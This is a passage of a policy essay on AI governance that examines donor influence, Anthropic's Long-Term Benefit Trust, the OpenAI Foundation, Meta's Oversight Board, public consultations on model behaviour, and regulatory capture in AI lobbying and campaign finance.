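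The defence is right that there is an imbalance but overstates it. Trade unions, civil rights groups and universities also work on AI, often without money from these donors, though few of them can examine a frontier model. Grants from donors with AI holdings are also a doubtful counterweight to the AI industry. Crozier (2026) made this charge against organisations that warn about AI's harms in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. A group's warning isn't false just because the group shares a funder with a company, but a group that calls itself independent should disclose its funders.

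Critics disagree about the donors' motives. Cruz thought they were protecting large AI companies from competition. Trump's officials accuse effective altruists of trying to hold AI companies back, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael has called their ideology "dangerous". A rule could slow the whole industry and still favour its leaders, so both charges could be true. But evidence that donors want a slowdown makes it less likely that they are simply protecting their investments.

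The complaint that a few donors have chosen the agenda for everyone is fairer, though it is weakened by evidence that the public shares their concerns. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Attention to catastrophes also hasn't stopped Congress from acting on present harms. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated fakes. The donors' choices probably did affect which questions got careful study. Officials who wanted help with pathogens had more specialists to call than those worried about AI in benefit offices.

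Donors could make their money a better counterweight by giving up control of it. If Anthropic sold $2 billion of its shares and put the proceeds into a trust with independent trustees, a 4 per cent return would provide $80 million a year indefinitely. That would cover more than two grants a year the size of Redwood Research's $36 million grant, and neither a fall in Anthropic's share price nor an unwelcome finding would affect it. The trustees would still need to answer to somebody, so unions, patients' groups and universities could each appoint some of them. The trust could also publish every rejected application, with the applicant's permission, so that outsiders could see which questions it had decided not to fund.

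## Oversight boards and public consultations run by AI companies

Anthropic has given formal power over parts of its business to trustees, OpenAI to a charity, and Meta to a panel of outsiders. Several AI companies have also asked samples of the public how their models should behave. Both kinds of check on a company's power have the same weakness, which is that the company designed them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

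Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that, to give this duty some force, the company created a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors, and gave all of it to an independent trust with five trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original schedule, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

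Anthropic's board now has seven seats. The trust elects four of them, though one of the four needs a further approval. The company's seven co-founders effectively choose the other three because they jointly own a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. Holders of ordinary shares split the rest of that vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, but their shares have no general vote (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*).

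Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Anthropic says that trustees have no financial stake in the company. But the trust's power over the board lets Anthropic use an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that trustees notify.

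Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). As a trustee, Cuéllar had helped choose the directors who supervise the company's executives. A waiting period for former trustees would deal with this conflict of interest, as it would for evaluators who join a company they have assessed.

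None of the four is an AI safety researcher. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke and Fontaine should be able to judge economic disruption and threats to national security, but they would need advisers to tell them whether a model was likely to escape its developers' control.

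### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's trustees can't order the company to hold back a model. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's stock market filing denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. If they thought a release too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the model could be released before they succeeded. They get advance notice of some decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to another party.

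The trust has made little use of its majority so far. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, but one of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May. Kingston, a business ethics professor, worked out that this left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The seat was still empty on 7 October, and the company's charter allowed the chief executive to break a tie (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post).

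For at least four and a half months, Dario Amodei could have outvoted the trust's directors if the board had split along those lines. There is no sign that he did. The trustees could have had their majority by filling the vacant seat, but a majority is hard to call an important safeguard if its holders can leave it unused for that long. As far as the public knows, the trustees have never removed a director or forced the company to change a decision.

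### Who can change the trust

Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust described a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The charter contained no such override before Anthropic went public, so loops inferred that the failsafe was in the trust agreement, which was unpublished in early October.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 changed which shareholders have influence. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This protects the company from trustees who go badly wrong, but it gives the final say to the people the trust is supposed to check. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees have a special class of stock with votes on certain limited matters. Many of them also own ordinary shares, so a long delay to a profitable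 model would cost them money.

Anthropic warns in its filing that outside investors who buy ordinary shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. This protects the trustees from shareholders who want faster profits, which is the main purpose of the design. The founders' extra votes will lapse once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's power has no expiry date, so the trustees may have more influence in twenty years than they do now.

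Going public made it easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic over its duties as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue such a company for failing to properly balance the interests it must consider. In a private company, they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. A pension fund or a rich campaigner could now bring a case, although courts give directors wide discretion if they were informed and had no conflict of interest. People harmed by Claude who own no shares still can't sue under this law.

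### The OpenAI Foundation

In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid", using a power that Anthropic's trustees have never used. The board had the legal right to do this, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

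The directors weakened their position by refusing to explain what Altman had done, and many employees sincerely thought the decision was wrong. Employees also stood to lose money, because they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The episode is the best available evidence of how such bodies work under pressure, and it shows that a board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive can't run an AI company if the staff would rather leave with him.

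In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control doesn't depend on its 26 per cent stake. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated conditions before allowing OpenAI to restructure. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve on that board.

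At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the Foundation's other directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. The attorneys general required at least two of the Foundation's directors to be off the company's board within a year. This gives the safety committee some independence from the company but leaves most of the overlap in place.

OpenAI's arrangement still has an advantage over Anthropic's because OpenAI made its promises to the elected attorneys general of two states, who can take it to court. An attorney general can also ask a court to remove a charity's directors if they betray its purpose. By contrast, a company that signed the White House accord could let its board's new safety committee lapse without breaking any law. But state attorneys general have large offices to run and few AI specialists, so their oversight probably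 works better against an open breach than against a bad judgement about risk.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the longest record of any of these bodies. It started taking cases in October 2020, and Meta added $150 million to its trust in 2022. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other members. Members serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision, so Meta can't dismiss a member for ruling against it. Meta could decline to renew the trust's funding when the current money runs out.

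The board has two quite different powers:

- **Decisions about individual posts bind Meta.** If the board rules that a photograph should go back up, Meta must restore it within seven days unless doing so would break the law.
- **Recommendations about Meta's rules are advisory.** Meta has 60 days to reply in public and may refuse.

In June 2023 Meta's Oversight Board overruled the company's decision to leave up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board also urged Meta to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta took the video down but refused to suspend him.

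Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and asked its Oversight Board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook couldn't invent an open-ended penalty, and gave it six months to choose a proper one. Facebook chose two years. During the review, Facebook refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, and the board, unlike a court, can't compel answers.

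Meta's Oversight Board reported in December 2025 that, by its own count, Meta had implemented about three quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations and had consistently carried out its binding decisions. That is a good record for a body with no legal power. But the percentage counts every recommendation equally, and translating a policy into another language is easier for a company than suspending a head of government. The binding decisions also cover very few posts. In 2021 users sent the board more than a million appeals, and it published 20 decisions, 14 of which went against Meta.

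Meta can also change the rules that the board interprets. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, without needing the board's approval. In April the board criticised the company for acting hastily and asked it to assess the effects of the changes on human rights. The board continued to issue decisions in 2026 under the new rules.

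Abiri uses Meta's Oversight Board as his main example of "legal mimicry," in which a company copies the form of a court. His objection to private constitutions also applies to the board, since a fair procedure can't justify Meta's power over public debate. A defender can reply that users are better off when the board restores their posts. Both points are right, because the board can help users without justifying Meta's power.

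An AI company could copy the part of the Oversight Board's work that succeeds, which is comparing each case with a published rule. An outside panel could hear appeals from people whose accounts the company had closed, or from researchers whose harmless questions its model kept refusing. The decision to release a dangerous model is harder to hand over to such a panel, because it comes before anybody has a complaint and the panel would have to judge a forecast of the model's effects.

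### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write the principles for a chatbot. The organizers chose participants to match the population by age, sex, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person.

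Polis sorts voters into groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. It then scores each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agrees with it, after a small correction for statements with few votes. The score prevents a large group from winning alone. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other 300, and everybody votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agreement in the group of 700 | Agreement in the group of 300 | Overall agreement | Score |
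|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 |
| B | 80% | 75% | 78.5% | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 |

An ordinary vote would treat the two statements as equally popular, but this method gives statement B a much higher score because both groups like it. The method is good at finding common ground but bad at settling disputes, because a statement that divides people drops out and the company then has to decide the matter in some other way.

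The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as training instructions. About half of the resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it forbade bad.

Anthropic then trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. They did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social characteristics in a standard test, including disability and physical appearance. On contentious questions, it was more likely to reframe the issue positively and less likely to refuse. The experiment compared only two models, so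 it can't show that public constitutions generally reduce bias, but it counters the concern that public input would make a model useless.

The public's constitution remained an experiment, though Anthropic adopted a principle about disability from it for later Claude models. Anthropic staff wrote the new and much longer constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026, with comments from outside specialists.

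### Democratic Inputs and later consultations

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI should behave, and said from the start that it wouldn't treat the results as binding. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One of the winners, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans about three divisive situations, such as what a chatbot should tell a girl who is considering an abortion. Participants described the values they thought should guide the answer and judged which values were wiser. Eighty-nine per cent thought the outcome was fair, even if the group preferred a value other than their own.

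The winning teams reported in January 2024, and OpenAI set up a small team to build on their work. In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a survey in which more than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings mostly matched its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged. For example, it declined to let its models write political messages tailored to particular readers, because of the risk of mass persuasion.

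The company was probably right to refuse, but its veto also lets it overrule the public for bad reasons, and participants have no way to appeal.

Meta's 2023 Community Forum on generative AI, run with Stanford University, was more deliberative than the Polis consultation, whose participants could vote but not argue with one another. The forum brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed the issues in small groups and could question experts.

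In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask Claude users what they hoped for and feared from AI. More than 80,000 people in 159 countries took part. But they were volunteers who already used Claude, so the results can't represent people who avoid AI or can't afford it. A representative sample of a thousand people would give a better picture of what the public thinks, though the interviews are better for discovering concerns that nobody at the company had considered.

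### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale of how much power such an exercise transfers, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The table shows the scale and what Anthropic would have had to do to reach the levels that Collective Constitutional AI didn't.

| Level | What the public process does | What Collective Constitutional AI lacked |
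|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since the company decides alone | |
| 1 | Informs the company, which interprets the result as it likes | Nothing, as it reached this level |
| 2 | Produces finished rules that take effect unless the company uses a veto procedure fixed in advance | Published criteria for merging, rewording and rejecting statements |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions within its remit | A commitment to use the result |
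| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition arises, and then binds | A trigger, such as the training of each major new model |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | A standing public body with control over the process itself |

Ovadya and colleagues rate both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums at about level 1. They rate the Oversight Board's policy advice at level 1 but its decisions on posts at level 4, because people can trigger a binding process without Meta's invitation.

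The level measures only how much power has been transferred, so Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately, for example whether participants represent the population, have enough information and discuss the issues properly. Quality matters because making the results of a poor process binding could be worse than ignoring them. The Oversight Board reaches level 4, although its members are unelected and were never meant to represent Meta's users. Collective Constitutional AI did well on representing Americans but badly on discussion.

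### Six questions for each device

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation | Oversight Board | Public consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Anthropic, through its charter | OpenAI, on terms agreed with two attorneys general | Meta | The company, each time |
| Who pays? | Presumably Anthropic, though trustees own no stake | Its own shares in OpenAI | Meta, through a trust | The company |
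| Who decides? | The trustees, on four of seven directors | The Foundation's board, on all directors | Its members on posts, Meta on policy | The company |
| What is published? | The trustees' names and main powers, but not their deliberations | The main terms of the restructuring | Decisions, reasons and Meta's replies | Methods and results, sometimes with data |
| Who can overturn it? | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Courts, if an attorney general sues | Nobody on a post, unless the law forbids the decision | The company |
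| What makes it bind? | Company law | Company law, charity law and promises to the states | Meta's charter for the board | Nothing |

### Who chooses the question

Critics of company consultations object that the company picks the question, selects the participants, edits the answers and makes the final decision. Anthropic asked Americans how a chatbot should talk to people, but not whether it should build a more powerful model, how quickly, or what risk of disaster would be too high. A participant who feared AI could agree with every principle in the final text without having had a chance to object to what worried them.

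Ovadya and colleagues partly support this complaint, although they favour such exercises. They think the case for public decisions is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out and the stakes are high enough to justify a public process. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release and the structures that control influential laboratories. Neither Anthropic's 2023 exercise nor OpenAI's 2025 survey put those decisions to the public. The companies consulted people on the tone and content of the answers, which matters, but kept for themselves the decisions that most affect people who never use their products.

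Defenders reply that nobody can hand over a decision until somebody has worked out how. It is now clear that a thousand strangers can produce a text that engineers can train a model on, which was reasonable to doubt before 2023. The process costs little, as OpenAI's ten grants totaled $1 million. Governments could use the same methods, for example if a legislature wanted a citizens' panel on AI. Ovadya and colleagues add that companies can experiment faster than governments, and that models are used across borders while most laws apply within one country.

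Their paper also argues that such processes would cost companies much less than complying with regulation after the fact or losing the public's trust. Two of its authors worked at Meta. Given this argument, a sceptic could expect companies to use consultations to delay regulation. That is a risk, but a consultation that stays at level 1 wouldn't give lawmakers much reason to hold off on regulating.

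On this defence, companies will move up the levels as they learn, but so far they haven't. Anthropic's 2023 exercise and OpenAI's 2025 survey informed the companies that ran them. Anthropic's 80,000 interviews gathered opinions without asking anyone to agree on a rule. Meta has shown since 2020 that a company can bind itself on small matters and keep its word, so the obstacle is not technical. Companies have good reason to be careful with safety rules, because a panel could make a dangerous mistake that engineers would notice, but a level 2 process would accommodate that concern.

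Anthropic could combine public consultation with oversight by its trustees. Each year, a random sample of people from several countries, with time to question experts, could decide one part of Claude's constitution, such as how Claude should treat political arguments. The text would take effect after 60 days unless the trustees vetoed it and published their reasons. Management could advise the trustees but couldn't veto the text. The participants wouldn't be elected representatives, and the process wouldn't end domination, since Anthropic could still abolish it. But named people would at least have to defend a decision to ignore the public. Writing the process into the company's charter would protect it better than announcing it in a blog post. Because the founders hold most of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, the charter would also have to require the trustees' consent to any amendment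 of the process.

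## How capture works and how it can be shown

Capture happens to rules that are supposed to serve the public. A company that overrules its own public consultation hasn't captured anything, because the consultation always belonged to the company. In the argument over AI, nearly every side accuses another of capture, usually on the evidence that a rule happened to suit the accused.

### Why a small industry can beat a large public

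In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler described regulation as something that industries buy and politicians sell. Industries want it because the state can compel people, which no company can do. The state can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought industries would usually prefer barriers against competitors over cash, because cash attracts newcomers who want a share. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but would have had to split it with every new refinery.

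Politicians supply regulation because they need votes and money, and an organised industry can provide both. The $5 billion came to about $25 for each American, too little to justify the time it would take to understand the quotas, let alone campaign against them. A company that received a tenth of the refiners' gain would have made $250 million a year. Voters also choose a representative on dozens of issues at once, so they can't vote on oil quotas separately.

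Stigler's best example is the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed lorries to carry only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but 14,000 pounds if they served one. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, for which lorries competed less effectively.

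Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though people now closely associate it with him.

In Stigler's account, officials respond to rewards. The legal scholar James Kwak describes a subtler route that he calls cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. They tend to agree with people they identify with, look up to or meet socially. Officials influenced in this way may sincerely believe that they are serving the public. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that this influence is hard to prove, because regulators' decisions always have several causes and nobody collects data on whose children go to school with lobbyists' children.

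### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. They compare the evidence to a murder inquiry. If a man quarrelled with his father days before the father was murdered, the police should certainly question him, but a court couldn't convict him for the quarrel. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

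- **What the public interest required.** The accuser has to say what good policy would have been, in terms specific enough for others to dispute.
- **A shift.** Policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
- **Action and intent.** The industry deliberately worked for the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Much of the well-known evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision with supervision that was "almost entirely nominal". Historians have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

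Stigler's method has a similar flaw. He thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. But every rule benefits somebody, so researchers can always find a beneficiary. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) discusses American rules that require companies to prove new drugs safe and effective. Large companies can afford the tests more easily than small ones, even if the rules do good overall. Compulsory AI tests would probably also favor large companies, whatever their intended purpose.

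The public interest is the hardest of the three to establish. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws Congress has passed as a benchmark, so that an agency is captured to the extent that special interests pull it away from those laws. This works less well for frontier AI in the United States because Congress has passed no general law on it.

Carpenter and Moss think the American case closest to proven capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes. By Stigler's count, it hadn't let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Even here, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that the airlines caused this. They accept that such a strict standard of proof will miss some real capture, since companies rarely write down an intention to harm the public. A regulator may therefore be captured even if nobody has proved it, and a citizen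 deciding whether to trust a regulator can reasonably require less proof of capture than a scholar accusing one.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a well-written testing rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year at a cost of $2 billion. If companies persuade the regulator to soften it until it prevents only $5 billion, the public still gains $3 billion a year. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, and the remedy is to repair the rule. If the rule still costs $2 billion but prevents only $1 billion of harm, and it keeps out rivals so that customers pay $3 billion more, the public loses $4 billion a year. This is strong capture, and the public would be better off without the rule. Companies can also weaken or remove rules that protect people, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Deregulation can't fix this kind of capture because it is what the companies wanted.

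### What AI policy experts think

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how companies influence American policy. The experts came from government, research institutes and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

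| Channel | Interviews that named it | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Presenting regulation as a way to lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research centres, or lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising good uses |
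| Status | 7 | Treating only people who build AI as qualified to judge it |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, or flattering invitations to speak |

Most of the experts who worried about capture feared it would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using rules against competitors, and one of them said this "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already keeps rivals out. Most didn't think companies had captured American AI policy yet. They disagreed about what the policy was for, naming 14 different goals between them, which makes it hard to say when policy has moved away from the public interest.

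Wei and colleagues suggest giving government enough technical staff to check what companies tell it, and paying for academics and auditors with money from outside the industry. They also want other groups to take part before officials draft a proposal, because officials decide at that stage what problem a law will address. Stricter ethics rules could cover officials who leave for companies. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure alone would do much, and many saw no practical remedy for cultural capture.

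The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much policy it changed. The sample wasn't random, and a printed list of channels may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews predate the large AI campaign funds, so the low count for donations is out of date. Wei and colleagues worked at RAND with money from its donors. They deliberately studied only corporate influence, so their results can't show whether safety donors, some of whom fund RAND, have too much influence.

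### Lobbying, campaign money and jobs

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. POGO, a watchdog group, analysed these reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) counted 324 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the second quarter, or three for every five members of Congress.

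These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, so Meta's includes matters unrelated to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) gives a narrower figure, almost $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025. None of the totals shows which policies a company lobbied for. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, partly on AI safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)), and it has often asked for more regulation than its rivals want.

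Campaign money is easier to interpret because the two main networks openly disagree. Leading the Future opposes strict AI rules. Its official filing shows that it received $50.3 million between its launch in August 2025 and the end of that year. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) traces $75 million of that to four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. According to Citation Needed, a project that tracks this money, an affiliated group called Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors.

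Public First, the rival network, supports candidates who favour safety rules. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026, so each network has money from a leading AI company or the president of one.

Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked both networks' spending for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of his analysis, reports that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's frontier AI law and who lost. Only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Backing a candidate who would win anyway doesn't change who sits in Congress, but it may help a donor get a hearing there.

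The money seems to have had less effect in November. According to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed lost, though a bad year for Republicans generally would explain much of that. Stigler's theory applies best when the public isn't paying attention, as with oil quotas, and by late 2026 many voters were paying attention to AI.

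No official count exists of people who move between government and AI companies. Former officials who register as lobbyists must list their recent government posts, but a company can hire one as a strategist without registering them. Individual cases are easy to find. Wei and colleagues were told of a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. In the other direction, Sriram Krishnan and Scott Kupor left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for the Trump administration, and Kupor is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Such moves also give the government knowledge it lacks, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the moves matter.

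### Three accusations

Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist), Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have all warned that large companies use safety rules to shut out rivals. Wei and colleagues question whether some warnings of this kind are sincere, since they serve the interests of the people who make them. Meta and Hugging Face had both built much of their AI work on openly published models, which licensing might have restricted.

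The best-documented episode is Sam Altman's appearance before a Senate committee in May 2023, when he proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* describes how one senator invited him to "tell us what rules to implement". OpenAI sought a rule that might have burdened its competitors, although Altman also told the senators that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups. Congress never passed the proposal, so policy didn't shift and there was no capture. Whether OpenAI was attempting capture depends on Altman's motives and on whether licensing would have harmed the public, and even people with no stake in OpenAI disagree about the harm.

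**Companies use private schemes to avoid law.** The Oxford Political Review article accuses technology companies of asking for regulation in public, lobbying against it and then offering to run a weaker scheme themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

The EU's AI Act is a test case. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of large general-purpose models. In November the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then working with the French AI company Mistral and lobbied to exempt it from the duties. The final Act kept binding duties but released developers of openly published models, such as Mistral's, from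 some of them, unless the models were among the most capable. A few weeks after the deal on the Act, Mistral launched its best model, which it did not openly publish, and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

This comes closer to capture than the licensing episode, because an elected parliament had said what it thought the public needed, a company lobbied against it and the rules moved part of the way toward the company's position. Yet the three governments were elected too, and France had its own reasons to want a national AI champion. Carpenter and Moss think that looser rules are less likely to count as capture when elected politicians choose them than when an agency acts alone. The record shows that Mistral lobbied and got part of what it wanted, but it is only a suspicion that its lobbying, and not French industrial policy, changed the Act.

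Senator Ted Cruz charged that safety donors had captured policy, citing their grants to RAND and RAND's drafts for President Biden's 2023 executive order. Carpenter and Moss allow that groups other than industry can capture policy, for example activists who value safety more than the public does. Policy did change in this case. But Cruz would have to show that making developers report their safety tests harmed the public, and that the donors intended more than to pay for experts who shared their concerns. The evidence shows that the donors had influence, but the harm and the intent are only suspected.

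| | Licensing proposal | Codes of conduct in the EU | RAND and Biden's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the aim against the public interest? | Disputed | Arguably, judged by Parliament's vote | Not shown |
| Did policy shift? | No | Partly | Yes, until Trump revoked the order |
| Did the accused act to cause it? | Yes, in public | Yes, but so did three governments | Donors paid for the experts, and nobody has shown that they asked for the text |
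| What is left to suspicion | Altman's motives | How much Mistral's lobbying mattered | The donors' intentions |

### Are private bodies easier to capture?

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) gives reasons to doubt a common assumption among people who distrust private AI bodies, that a public agency would resist the industry better. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulated national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, would apply to them. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. In 2003 the same office proposed to override more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and most of those that weren't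 form letters objected, but it kept the core of the plan.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, was perhaps the worst offender. It appears to have courted banks as fee-paying customers by promising light regulation, and it let IndyMac, which failed in 2008, backdate new capital to make its finances look healthier. Another bank, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the office's income. Because banks could choose their regulator by changing their type of licence, this public agency had the same reason to please them as an auditor has to please a client who can go elsewhere.

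Kwak doesn't conclude that the banks had captured these agencies. At the time, serious people argued that freer markets would make credit cheaper, and a bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was bad when officials made it.

Even so, private bodies are probably easier to influence. A company that wants to move an agency has to win over officials it didn't appoint, under a law it didn't write, while opponents send in objections. The founders of a body like SAFA can write the rules they prefer, and "capture" hardly describes this because the body was never independent of them. Influence over a private body also leaves less evidence. Kwak could count the letters to the banking regulator because they were public, whereas anyone studying JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, can't establish how many of its members work for industry.

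Agencies, however, are more worth capturing. The banking regulator could override the laws of 25 objecting states, which no private body can do. Stigler's theory therefore predicts that companies will try hardest to influence the bodies that can compel people. The most dangerous body would be one that its members control and whose approval everyone needs.

When a public agency fails, elected politicians can also get rid of it. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010, after the financial crisis, and had earlier closed the Civil Aeronautics Board. Congress took decades to close the board, and customers who had overpaid for flights in the meantime got nothing back. But users of a private AI body would have no vote that could close it.

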